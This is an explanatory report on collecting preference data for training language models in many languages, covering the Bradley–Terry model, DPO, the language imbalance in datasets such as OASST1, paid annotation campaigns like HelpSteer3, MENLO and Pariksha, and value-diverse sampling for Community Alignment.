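# Collecting preference data for language models in many languages

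## What preference data is and why most of it is in English

Preference data consists of judgements about which of two or more responses to the same request is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it near the end of training. By then a model has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents, and has usually been trained further on example answers that people wrote. The comparisons are used to steer the model towards responses that people prefer, a step called preference optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Most openly available preference data is in English.

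### One record, from prompt to judgement

In an invented example, a user in São Paulo types the prompt *Perdi meu RG. O que eu faço?* ("I've lost my identity card. What do I do?"), and two models each write a candidate response. Response A is in fluent, idiomatic Brazilian Portuguese, but it sends the user to a *Loja de Cidadão*, a government service centre that exists in Portugal and not in Brazil. Response B correctly tells the user to report the loss to the police and then book a slot at the state's identification office, but its Portuguese is poor. It uses *fazer um compromisso*, a word-for-word translation of "make an appointment" that a Brazilian would read as making a commitment.

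A rater compares the two responses and picks B because only B works, even though A reads more smoothly. This choice is a preference judgement. The prompt and the two responses, with B marked as preferred, make up a preference pair.

A preference pair records little of the rater's reasoning. The rater here preferred B for its local knowledge even though A was more fluent, but the record shows only that B won. A rater from Lisbon who had used a *Loja de Cidadão* (a Portuguese public service centre) and never owned an RG (a Brazilian identity card) might have picked A. Some projects collect more detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave raters six grades of preference, a seventh option for "neither response is valid" and space for a short reason.

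### From judgements to scores

To learn from thousands of such verdicts, developers need a rule that connects them to a number for each response. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a score, and the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. With scores a and b for responses A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

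Suppose response A has a score of 0.5 and response B a score of 1.5. B's score is higher by 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that B wins 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from an older idea in the study of choice, that a rater perceives each response's true score plus some random noise and picks the response with the higher total.

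That account treats disagreement as noise, which matters once raters come from several places. The formula gives the same scores whether each rater chooses B 73% of the time or 73% of raters always choose B and the other 27%, perhaps all from Portugal, always choose A.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that adding to both scores any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Since the prompt fixes the language in most datasets, comparisons among Portuguese responses and comparisons among Thai responses cannot, by themselves, show whether the Thai responses are worse overall.

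A reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores. Developers usually start from a language model that has already had some fine-tuning and add a final layer that outputs a single number. The network scores the preferred response and the rejected one, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference into a probability for the rater's actual choice. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the network gave B a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose B and 1.31 if the rater chose A. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty over all pairs. The reward model can then score responses that nobody has rated, including responses in languages absent from its training pairs, though its scores in those languages may be of very little use.

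### Offline and online preference optimisation

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not need a separate reward model. It is an offline method, meaning that it uses a fixed set of preference pairs and the language model generates no new responses during training. For each pair, DPO makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before training. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but a response's score is now a constant times the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on training.

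Online methods have the language model write new responses during training, and a reward model scores them. One such method is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied to language models. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and RLOO compares each one's score with the average of the others. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, their differences from those averages are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Training then makes the first response more probable and the third less probable. A penalty helps keep the model close to its starting version. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar method, GRPO, which uses nearly the same comparison within a group of responses.

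The training method affects what data a developer has to collect. Training a model directly in Portuguese with DPO requires Portuguese preference pairs. RLOO needs only Portuguese prompts at this stage, but every update depends on how well the reward model scores Portuguese, which depends on the preference pairs used to train it.

### Languages, varieties and populations

Portuguese is a language, and Brazilian Portuguese is one of its varieties. A language variety is a language as people use it in one place or script, so Hindi in Latin letters is also a variety. A population is a group of people whose preferences a set of judgements might represent, such as the adults of Brazil. A dataset can cover one of these well and the others poorly. Wang and colleagues did not separate Simplified from Traditional Chinese when they selected prompts, so their "Chinese" data mixes the two written varieties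 in unknown proportions.

It is harder to tell which populations a dataset represents. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer project covering 35 languages. In a survey on the project's Discord chat server, 89.1% of respondents were male and the median age was 26, but only 270 of the more than 13,500 volunteers replied. Spanish judgements from such a group are weak evidence of what Spanish speakers in general prefer. The problem also affects work in a single language. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 95 papers, found it still unclear how to collect feedback in an unbiased way, especially on subjective matters.

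### Translationese and cross-lingual transfer

Translation is the obvious way to extend English data to other languages, but translated text tends to keep traces of its source, known as translationese. These appear in word order, stock phrases and literal renderings such as the Portuguese *fazer um compromisso*. If both responses in a pair have them, a model may still learn from the pair which answer is more helpful, but it can hardly learn what natural Portuguese looks like.

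Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, suspect that translation artefacts help explain the poor results of earlier multilingual projects, which had translated their preference pairs from English. They also note that repeatedly translating the same pairs reduces the variety of the data. In their own data, they paired a response translated from English with one that a model had written directly in the target language, so that training would steer the model away from translationese. The translated response came out worse 91% of the time. Translationese alone can't explain that figure, because the two responses came from different models.

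Unrepresentative language data can also lead a model to mistranslate. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, repeats the foundation's warning that when a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken, a model with such data could translate this into English as having "thrown away water".

Cross-lingual transfer is improvement in one language that comes from training data in another. It can happen because a multilingual model uses one set of parameters for all its languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (Zhu, Supryadi and colleagues, 2024) describes it in models from as early as 2019. Dang and colleagues found that preference optimisation on English pairs alone improved responses in other languages, and that adding a few more languages strengthened the effect. They also warn that transfer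 can be negative, meaning that training in one language makes the model worse in another.

English pairs could plausibly teach a model some of the lessons in the invented Brazilian record, such as giving the steps in order and answering the question the user asked. They are much less likely to teach it that Brazil has no *Loja de Cidadão*, or that *compromisso* is the wrong word.

### How thin the supply is

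Wang and colleagues compare their dataset with eight earlier general-purpose ones, the oldest from April 2022. Two of the nine are multilingual: OpenAssistant Conversations, from April 2023, and their own, from March 2025. For almost two years, the only multilingual dataset on the list was OpenAssistant Conversations, which volunteers made. Wang and colleagues chose the list themselves, and it is incomplete, since it omits the translated collections that Dang and colleagues discuss.

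OpenAssistant was the first open multilingual dataset of this general kind. Its volunteers wrote prompts on a website, wrote replies in the role of the assistant, and ranked the replies. They were therefore mostly ranking one another's prose and not a model's output, which Kilcher and colleagues suggest may partly explain why their reward models brought less consistent gains than OpenAI had reported with rankings of model output. OpenAssistant's *Dataset Card for OASST1* has the number of messages in each language:

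| Language | Messages | Share of all 161,443 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71,956 | 44.6% |
| Spanish | 43,061 | 26.7% |
| Russian | 9,089 | 5.6% |
| German | 5,279 | 3.3% |
| Chinese | 4,962 | 3.1% |
| Next eight languages together | 17,765 | 11.0% |
| Remaining 22 languages together | 8,407 | 5.2% |

OpenAssistant covers many languages but very unevenly, with 71% of its messages in two of them. The number of messages in each of the other languages has little to do with how many people speak it. Catalan has 2,260 messages and Basque 947, while Arabic has 666 and Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers, has 82. Wang and colleagues rate the dataset's quality as poor, citing limited quality controls, though they were presenting a competing dataset.

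The counts also overstate how much preference data the small languages have, because they include all messages. More than half of these are prompts or other user turns, which the rankings of assistant replies do not cover. Of the project's 66,497 conversations, 52,159 consist only of an opening prompt. Slovak, with 19 messages in all, can have yielded at most a handful of comparisons.

Kilcher and colleagues attribute the distribution to recruitment. The project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source developers, and well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning then publicised it. In other projects, the imbalance often comes from the prompts, which many projects take from logs of real chatbot use. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that in May 2025 visits to ChatGPT per internet user were nearly 50 times higher in high-income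 countries than in low-income ones. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, estimate that countries whose main languages have little data have about 20% fewer AI users than their wealth and demographics would predict. Fewer users produce fewer prompts, and votes on public voting sites are likewise in the languages of the people who visit them. Cost adds to the imbalance. Dang and colleagues call human annotation in many languages expensive and slow, and note that most work on replacing the raters with models has also been in English.

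### The wider shortage of text and speech

A shortage of text underlies the shortage of judgements. *How well does AI speak your language?*, an August 2026 World Bank article by the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler, plots the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of the addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers and little presence online. Mahler infers from this that AI models are often too inaccurate to be useful in those languages, but the article does not test any models or discuss preference data. Another World Bank report includes evidence somewhat closer to training data. It finds that English, which 19% of the world's people speak, makes up 45% of web addresses and 56% of the open datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. The 56% figure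 covers datasets of every kind, not only preference data.

A month later the Gates Foundation launched a coalition on the problem. According to the foundation's announcement, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), the coalition's 60 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, along with language-technology groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat. The coalition aims to let an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The partners promise open data infrastructure, benchmarks to track progress, working tools, and safeguards for privacy and consent.

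The emphasis is on text and, even more, on speech. ABC News describes one large collection effort, Project Vaani, in which Google is funding more than 150,000 hours of audio recordings from every district of India, partly to capture dialects. Neither the announcement nor the commitment itself, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, mentions preference judgements. They could fit under the open data or the benchmarks, and the partners have given themselves a year to settle the detailed workstreams. More text and speech would still help, because when a model writes poor Bengali, raters have to choose between two poor responses.

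## Paid annotation campaigns in many languages

A developer who pays raters can choose which languages to cover instead of depending on whoever volunteers. The source of the prompts also affects what the raters judge, and three campaigns from 2024 and 2025 used different sources. NVIDIA took prompts from shared chatbot conversations for HelpSteer3-Preference, Meta adapted English templates for MENLO, and Microsoft and the Indian data company Karya had native speakers write new questions for Pariksha.

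### Prompts from chatbot conversations

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer3-Preference to train reward models. Most of its 40,476 samples are in English, and the multilingual part has 8,063 samples in 13 languages. The prompts for that part came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023. Wang and colleagues sampled them by language, in proportion to each language's presence in ShareGPT:

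| Language | Share of multilingual samples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30.2% | 2,435 |
| Korean | 10.4% | 840 |
| French | 10.1% | 815 |
| Spanish | 10.1% | 815 |
| Japanese | 7.0% | 565 |
| German | 6.2% | 500 |
| Russian | 6.0% | 485 |
| Portuguese | 5.6% | 450 |
| Italian | 5.2% | 420 |
| Vietnamese | 2.4% | 195 |
| Dutch | 2.4% | 195 |
| Polish | 2.2% | 175 |
| Indonesian | 2.1% | 170 |

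Chinese has 14 times as many samples as Indonesian, which has more than 200 million speakers. Some languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, have none.

Many of the conversations have several turns, with the assistant's side written by ChatGPT. To keep ChatGPT text out of their data, Wang and colleagues kept the users' messages and had other models regenerate the earlier assistant turns. A user's follow-up question can therefore be a poor fit for the new turn before it. Wang and colleagues looked through about a hundred of these conversations and judged the problem rare.

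The final responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose terms allowed commercial use. They ranged in size from a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. Two different models answered each prompt.

A translation company called Translated recruited the multilingual raters, who had to be fluent in the language they were judging. Three to five raters judged each sample independently, and they could search the web but not use a language model. Each rater first graded both responses from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and then chose one of the seven preference options. Raters were supposed to base the strength of their preference on the difference in helpfulness scores, choosing "much better" if it was more than two points. They also had to explain their choice in 10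 to 50 words of English, which would exclude people who speak only Vietnamese or Indonesian.

The raters lived in dozens of countries, with 12.9% in mainland China, 6.0% in Taiwan, 3.5% in Brazil and 1.4% in Portugal. Russia is not among the listed locations, so Russian speakers living elsewhere presumably judged the Russian samples.

The instructions put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Raters could consider small grammatical errors only when two responses otherwise looked equal. In the invented example from São Paulo, these rules clearly favour the response with correct advice in poor Portuguese. A model trained on such verdicts learns more about giving useful answers than about writing natural prose.

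Answering in the wrong language was a more serious fault. The response lost points for clarity, and therefore for helpfulness, depending on how much the change of language would hurt the user. Raters had to assume that the user also knew English, so an English answer to a Chinese prompt lost two points, while a Japanese answer lost four, enough to take a perfect score down to the minimum. If the prompt mixed two languages, a response in either was acceptable. The assumption about English may suit people who were using ChatGPT in early 2023, but it makes the penalty for an English reply fairly light, and many people who need a model in their own language can't read English.

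Raters also had to skip some types of prompt entirely, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice and anything that needed non-trivial code. The multilingual part is therefore of very little use for training a model to help a Korean programmer in Korean or answer a health question in Polish.

Wang and colleagues found that multilingual raters often judged the two responses to be close in quality, whereas raters of the English parts more often saw a clear winner. One explanation they offer is that ChatGPT was weak in languages other than English in early 2023, so people asked it easier questions, which most models could answer. But a different company, Scale AI, managed the English raters, and it may have trained them to state stronger preferences.

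On pay, Wang and colleagues report only that Translated's active raters earn at least their local minimum wage. The company also limits new sign-ups and matches raters with jobs, which cuts the unpaid time they spend looking for work.

### One set of templates for 47 varieties

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of whether a response reads as if a native speaker had written it. Its dataset has 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, with about 137 in each.

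The list separates Brazilian from European Portuguese and Mexican from European Spanish. It also includes Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, as many people type them. South-East Asia has five varieties (Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese), and sub-Saharan Africa has one, Kenyan Swahili. The pairs are split evenly by variety rather than by language, so English, with four varieties, has about 547 pairs, four times as many as Swahili.

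Each prompt tests one of four dimensions of quality:

| Dimension | What raters assess | Pairs | Example prompt, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Grammar, word choice, coherence and clarity | 1,820 | What one change would you make to your country's education system? |
| Tone | Whether the response is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair | 1,410 | I feel lost and have been stuck for weeks. |
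| Localised tone | Fit with local expressions, manners and humour | 1,815 | How would you politely ask for more food at a friend's family gathering in this country? |
| Localised factuality | Accuracy and completeness in the local context | 1,378 | How might a guest help a host family prepare for this holiday, and what do the tasks symbolise? |

That works out to about 30 to 40 pairs per dimension in each of the 47 varieties. This is enough to detect a large difference between two models in Thai fluency, but not a small one.

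Whitehouse and colleagues started from English templates with slots for details such as a country, a nationality or a holiday. Native speakers from the region translated the templates and filled the slots with something locally relevant. For the holiday question, a translator in Mexico might have chosen "Mexico" and "the Day of the Dead". The method draws on the linguist Allan Bell's theory of audience design, which holds that people adjust their style to whoever they are addressing. A prompt that establishes the audience should therefore bring out a style that suits that audience.

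The two responses to each prompt came from a small group of strong models: GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick with and without web search, and Gemini 1.5 with web search. At least three raters saw the pair side by side, in random order, and graded each response from 1 to 5. In the experiments, the response with the higher grade counts as preferred, and equal grades count as a tie. Grades carry more information than a simple choice because they also show whether the preferred response was good or just better than a poor one.

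The raters were also native speakers from the region, and they worked from detailed rubrics. For localised factuality, a response could get the lowest grade for inventing facts or for explaining basic local customs to local people as if they were exotic. For fluency, using the wrong regional word, such as "elevator" where people say "lift", counted as a fault. Some criteria reflect Meta's own tastes and products. Responses earn credit under one tone rubric for relevant use of the "Reels plugin", a tool named after Meta's short-video format, and the descriptions of the top fluency grades mention bullet points.

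The research team developed the rubrics from a pilot in Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian, languages that some of its members speak. Even these members could not agree reliably on the first localised-tone prompts, so the team rewrote the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and built a new annotation tool. For the full campaign, the team also trained one or two expert raters per language to give the other raters feedback. Third-party companies recruited the translators and raters and paid them "based on local regulations", but the rate is not reported.

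### Twenty questions in each language

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) set out to rank models for Indian users in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada, Marathi, Odia, Bengali, Gujarati and Punjabi. Native speakers at Microsoft and Karya wrote 20 prompts in each language: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. They followed shared guidelines but did not translate each other's prompts. The health and finance questions, such as how a debit card differs from a credit card, are similar across languages. The cultural questions are more specific to each language. A Kannada prompt asks why film actors have not risen in Karnataka's politics as they have in neighbouring states.

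Thirty models took part, 20 of them tuned specifically for Indian languages, though no language had all 30. Within each language, every model was compared with every other model on every prompt. Hindi had 20 models, or 190 pairs, which gave 3,800 comparisons across 20 prompts. Another 380 repeated earlier comparisons with the two responses swapped, to check for consistency, for a total of 4,180. Marathi had only 12 models and so 1,452 comparisons. A language's share of the judgements therefore depended on how many models existed for it, not on its number of speakers.

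Karya employs people in every Indian state, with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. Watts and colleagues believe theirs was the first such evaluation to include these communities, although they recorded no demographic details except native language. The workers used a smartphone app, and the models' answers had to be under 300 words to suit the screen. For each comparison, a worker chose the first response, the second or a tie, then recorded a spoken explanation of 20 to 35 seconds, which had to cover why the chosen response was better and why the other was worse. The instructions discouraged ties. If one response was 30–40% relevant and the other was garbage, workers should choose the partly relevant one.

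Three workers from each language later described the experience. Most found comparing two responses easier than grading a single response for accuracy and language, which they also did for this project. Grammatical errors made many of the Odia and Tamil responses hard to read. Most of these workers had never worked with a language model's output before.

Workers earned 10 rupees per item, about 0.12 US dollars at the time, and an item took about five minutes, so they earned about 120 rupees, or 1.40 dollars, an hour. Watts and colleagues describe Karya's pay as several times the Indian minimum wage. Three workers judged each of the 21,690 comparisons, so at this rate all 65,070 judgements cost about 650,000 rupees in wages, or under 8,000 dollars. This excludes training, software and Karya's own costs.

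The three campaigns look rather different once prompts and comparisons are counted separately:

| | Wang and colleagues | Whitehouse and colleagues | Watts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | MENLO | Pariksha |
| Coverage | 13 languages | 47 varieties | 10 languages |
| Prompts in each | About 170 to 2,435 | About 137 | 20 |
| Comparisons in each | About 170 to 2,435 | About 137 | 1,452 to 4,180 |
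| Raters per comparison | 3 to 5 | At least 3 | 3 |
| Verdict | Seven options | Two grades from 1 to 5 | First, second or tie |
| Pay | At least the local minimum wage | According to local regulations | 10 rupees per item |

Pariksha has more Marathi comparisons than HelpSteer3-Preference has in any language except Chinese, but they all concern the same 20 questions. This design is sensible for ranking 12 models but poor for training a reward model, because 20 questions cover very little of what Marathi speakers might ask. Watts and colleagues recognise that the design can't scale to hundreds of prompts, because each new prompt requires comparing every pair of models, and they planned to use fewer comparisons per prompt in future.

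### Translated, localised and locally written prompts

Translating a finished set of English prompts is the cheapest approach, but none of these three campaigns did only that. M-RewardBench, a test set for reward models in 23 languages, consists of translated prompts and responses. Because every language has the same questions, differences in a model's results between languages are easier to interpret. But a question translated into Indonesian can still be about American tax forms, which the raters may never have seen.

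Localisation keeps some of that comparability. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of safety prompts, localised its prompts in a separate step after translation. The researchers translated English prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the results. Native speakers on the research team then reworded the prompts to fit local circumstances and checked one another's work. This left a literal and a localised version of the same request. A preference campaign could show both versions to the same raters to measure how much localisation changes their judgements. HelpSteer3-Preference, MENLO and Pariksha did not do this, so they can't show how large the effect is.

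MENLO's templates let a Thai and a Turkish prompt test the same thing with different local details. Their weakness is that the questions were first conceived in English. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how its speakers organise what they say, but say they chose to spend their resources on native raters instead.

The slots also produce questions that a Japanese user has little reason to ask, such as how to behave at a Japanese friend's dinner table or what a guest does in a Japanese home during a holiday. These are questions a visitor would ask, though they are written in Japanese. They also fit poorly with the rubric on explaining basic customs to locals, since a guest might welcome the explanation.

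Pariksha's prompts avoid this. Only someone who follows politics in southern India would think to ask about film actors in Karnataka. But because the prompts differ between languages, the results can't be compared directly. If a model does worse in Kannada than in Telugu, its Kannada may be weaker, or the Kannada questions may be harder. Although the prompts are local, researchers and company staff wrote them, so they reflect what those people thought others would want to know.

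*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, an Indian evaluation of health chatbots in which civil society groups and users helped decide what to ask and how to score the answers. For *UPDESH* (2025), researchers used the same collection process with a non-profit organisation to gather 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages. The questions cover health, education, finance and law, including topics such as family disputes, savings and care for the elderly. HelpSteer3-Preference's raters would have had to skip many of them as requests for high-risk advice.

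ShareGPT's prompts are realistic for a different reason: people typed them because they wanted an answer, without following a template or guidelines. But the prompts reflect what early ChatGPT users wanted from a model that was often poor in their language, and they include little or nothing in languages those users seldom typed.

### Indonesian and the shortage of African campaigns

The best-documented recent campaign in a South-East Asian language is *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, July 2025), which collected judgements in Indonesian on 522 prompts in ten categories, including creative writing, translation, mathematics and safety. Native speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch. The mathematics and coding tasks were adapted from teaching materials and websites, and the summarisation tasks used real articles and essays.

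Five models answered each prompt: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. Two independent groups of native speakers graded every response from 1 to 5 for relevance and fluency, and picked the one they liked best overall. Wiyono and colleagues turned these ratings into 4,099 preference pairs. Five responses make ten possible pairs per prompt, or 5,220 in all. About a fifth of these are missing, presumably because the ratings tied.

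Rating five responses at once is an efficient way to get pairs. It produced 4,099 pairs, 24 times the number of Indonesian samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, from only three times as many prompts. The separate fluency grade also records unnatural wording, which HelpSteer3-Preference's raters mostly had to overlook. Wiyono and colleagues caution that they had few raters, from a fairly narrow section of the population, so the data may not reflect the range of opinion in Indonesia.

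No comparably documented campaign in an African language seems to have appeared in 2026. The undated dataset page for *IlùBench* lists a public sample of 500 Igbo preference pairs as forthcoming. Other projects have used models to produce preference data. For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a language-tutoring project, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferred responses and small Llama and Gemma models wrote the rejected ones. Outside Africa, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used a model to score candidate responses because its developers lacked the resources to collect human preferences.

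It seems possible to find qualified annotators, at least for small teams. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset of safety labels, ten coordinators each recruited and supervised three native speakers of one African language. The coordinators recruited through an African AI community and favoured people with experience in linguistics, annotation or translation. The annotators signed contracts that stated the purpose and the pay, and trained with videos and written guidelines. The same arrangement could produce preference judgements, but three experienced annotators per language would be a very small and probably well-educated sample of its speakers.

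### What raters earn

Of the three large campaigns, only Pariksha published a pay rate. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), another safety dataset, researchers paid 18 US dollars an hour to 32 graduates who were native speakers of seven languages used in South-East Asia. Ten rated Indonesian, but only two each rated Thai and Filipino, and all of them had to pass an English test.

A comparison that takes five minutes and needs three raters costs about 0.36 dollars at Pariksha's rate and 4.50 dollars at SEA-Guard's. The second figure is only a rough guide, since SEA-Guard's raters were checking safety labels, not comparing responses. At these rates, 4,500 dollars could pay for 12,500 comparisons or 1,000, depending on where the raters live and what skills the project requires.

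Some projects pay by the item and offer academic credit as an alternative. Contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a collection of exam questions, could choose between co-authorship and a basic rate of 0.50 to 0.70 dollars per question. The rate rose with the number of questions delivered, on a scale starting at 300, and contributors could earn small bonuses for exams that were hard to extract and for covering several subjects. A similar scheme for preference judgements would reward people for judging many comparisons. This could help a language with few available raters, but its data would then reflect the preferences of only a few people.

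## National samples and public voting sites

Three fluent raters can usually tell whether an answer in Thai reads well, but they are a poor guide to what Thai speakers in general want from a chatbot. Most paid campaigns don't try to find that out. A developer who wants to know has to decide whose preferences will represent the language's speakers. The developer can recruit people who resemble the population, as opinion polls do, or open a public website and count the votes of whoever visits.

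### A survey in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) took the polling approach in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Most of them work at Meta, and a first version of the paper came out in 2025. The paper's survey, which used nationally representative samples, is easy to confuse with its public dataset, Community Alignment, whose raters were not representative.

For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. Every participant saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother. Professional translators put the prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Half of the Indian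 participants chose to read them in English.

Participants picked their favourite of four responses. Zhang and colleagues wanted these choices to reveal people's values, so they used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance. For 70% of the prompts, three of the responses varied along one of these scales, with one at each end and one in the middle. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was instructed to write these three, and the fourth was its ordinary answer.

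A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and a participant's position on the scale was the average of their scores. The second scale worked the same way. In all five countries, most scores lay near the middle, but many people leaned towards each of the four corners, and the countries looked alike overall. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday requests don't bring out the national differences that appear in World Values Survey answers about God or abortion. If so, knowing that a user is Italian does little to help predict which of these answers the user will like.

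The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words. A GPT-4o-based judge classified each answer by which side of the balanced response it fell on, and its labels matched hand labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two scales. To measure the mismatch between models and people, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

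The models stayed mostly in the same corner in French, Italian and Portuguese, but were less tightly clustered. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

The 41% figure doesn't mean that the other 59% of people disliked what the models write. Americans picked the ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random picking. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the ordinary answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it would give those positions two of the four options. This is reasonable, but it discards most of the American choices and what may be the clearest difference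 between the countries.

The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, roughly seven per scale, and a typical American would have had fewer than three left on each after the exclusion. A person with no leaning who picked at random among the three remaining responses on three prompts would score off-centre 74% of the time. Some of the spread among individuals is therefore probably chance. The models' averages vary less by chance because they cover all the prompts.

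The models have also aged. The newest dates from spring 2025, so the 41% describes an earlier generation.

### Why similar candidates hide preferences

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, a religious user still has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for the secular answer that user disliked least.

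Developers usually generate candidates by independent sampling. They send the same prompt to a model several times, or to several models, and no response depends on any other. If each response has a probability p of expressing traditional values, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If each response has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four has about a 15% chance of including a traditional one. This matches the average that Zhang and colleagues measured across independently sampled sets of four; 30% of sets included a response expressing survival values. If the chance were 4% for every prompt, a rater would need 23 responses to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not reliably help; responses can differ in wording and still express the same values.

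The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which each response makes similar ones less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model, in a single prompt, for four responses "that represent diverse values". The model writes all four in the same output, so it can make each differ from those before it. Average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the prompt mentioned neither.

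One test prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent answers all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one answer treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested starting it for just five minutes, and the fourth said that life isn't all about productivity.

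### A test on PRISM

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and other researchers published in 2024, is a test of whether using more models solves the problem. Its 1,500 raters talked to models about subjects that involve values, and the first responses in their conversations came from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse open preference dataset before theirs.

They kept PRISM's opening prompts and compared three sets of candidates: independent responses from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses, and negatively correlated responses from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge then simulated a rater who always prefers one value, such as tradition. A model trained on these choices should favour that value more often than before. The table shows the win rates of Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO against the original model, as scored by the same judge. A rate of 50%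 means training made no difference.

| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model with the new instruction did better than 21 models without it, even for the values that models already tend to express. Results with other training methods were less consistent. The larger Llama model reached only 55% for secular-rational values with GRPO, and the smaller one was at 43% after being shown ten examples of survival-oriented choices.

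The machine judge both labelled the data and graded the results, so the experiment used no human preferences. This hardly matters for the negative finding, because if training can't learn the preferences of a perfectly consistent machine rater from independent candidates, it is unlikely to do better with inconsistent people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the positive finding is weaker because they tested only these two scales. Only 1% of PRISM's comparisons are in a language other than English, so the experiment also can't show how well the method works in Hindi or Portuguese.

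### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, with raters from the same five countries:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Raters in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |
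| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
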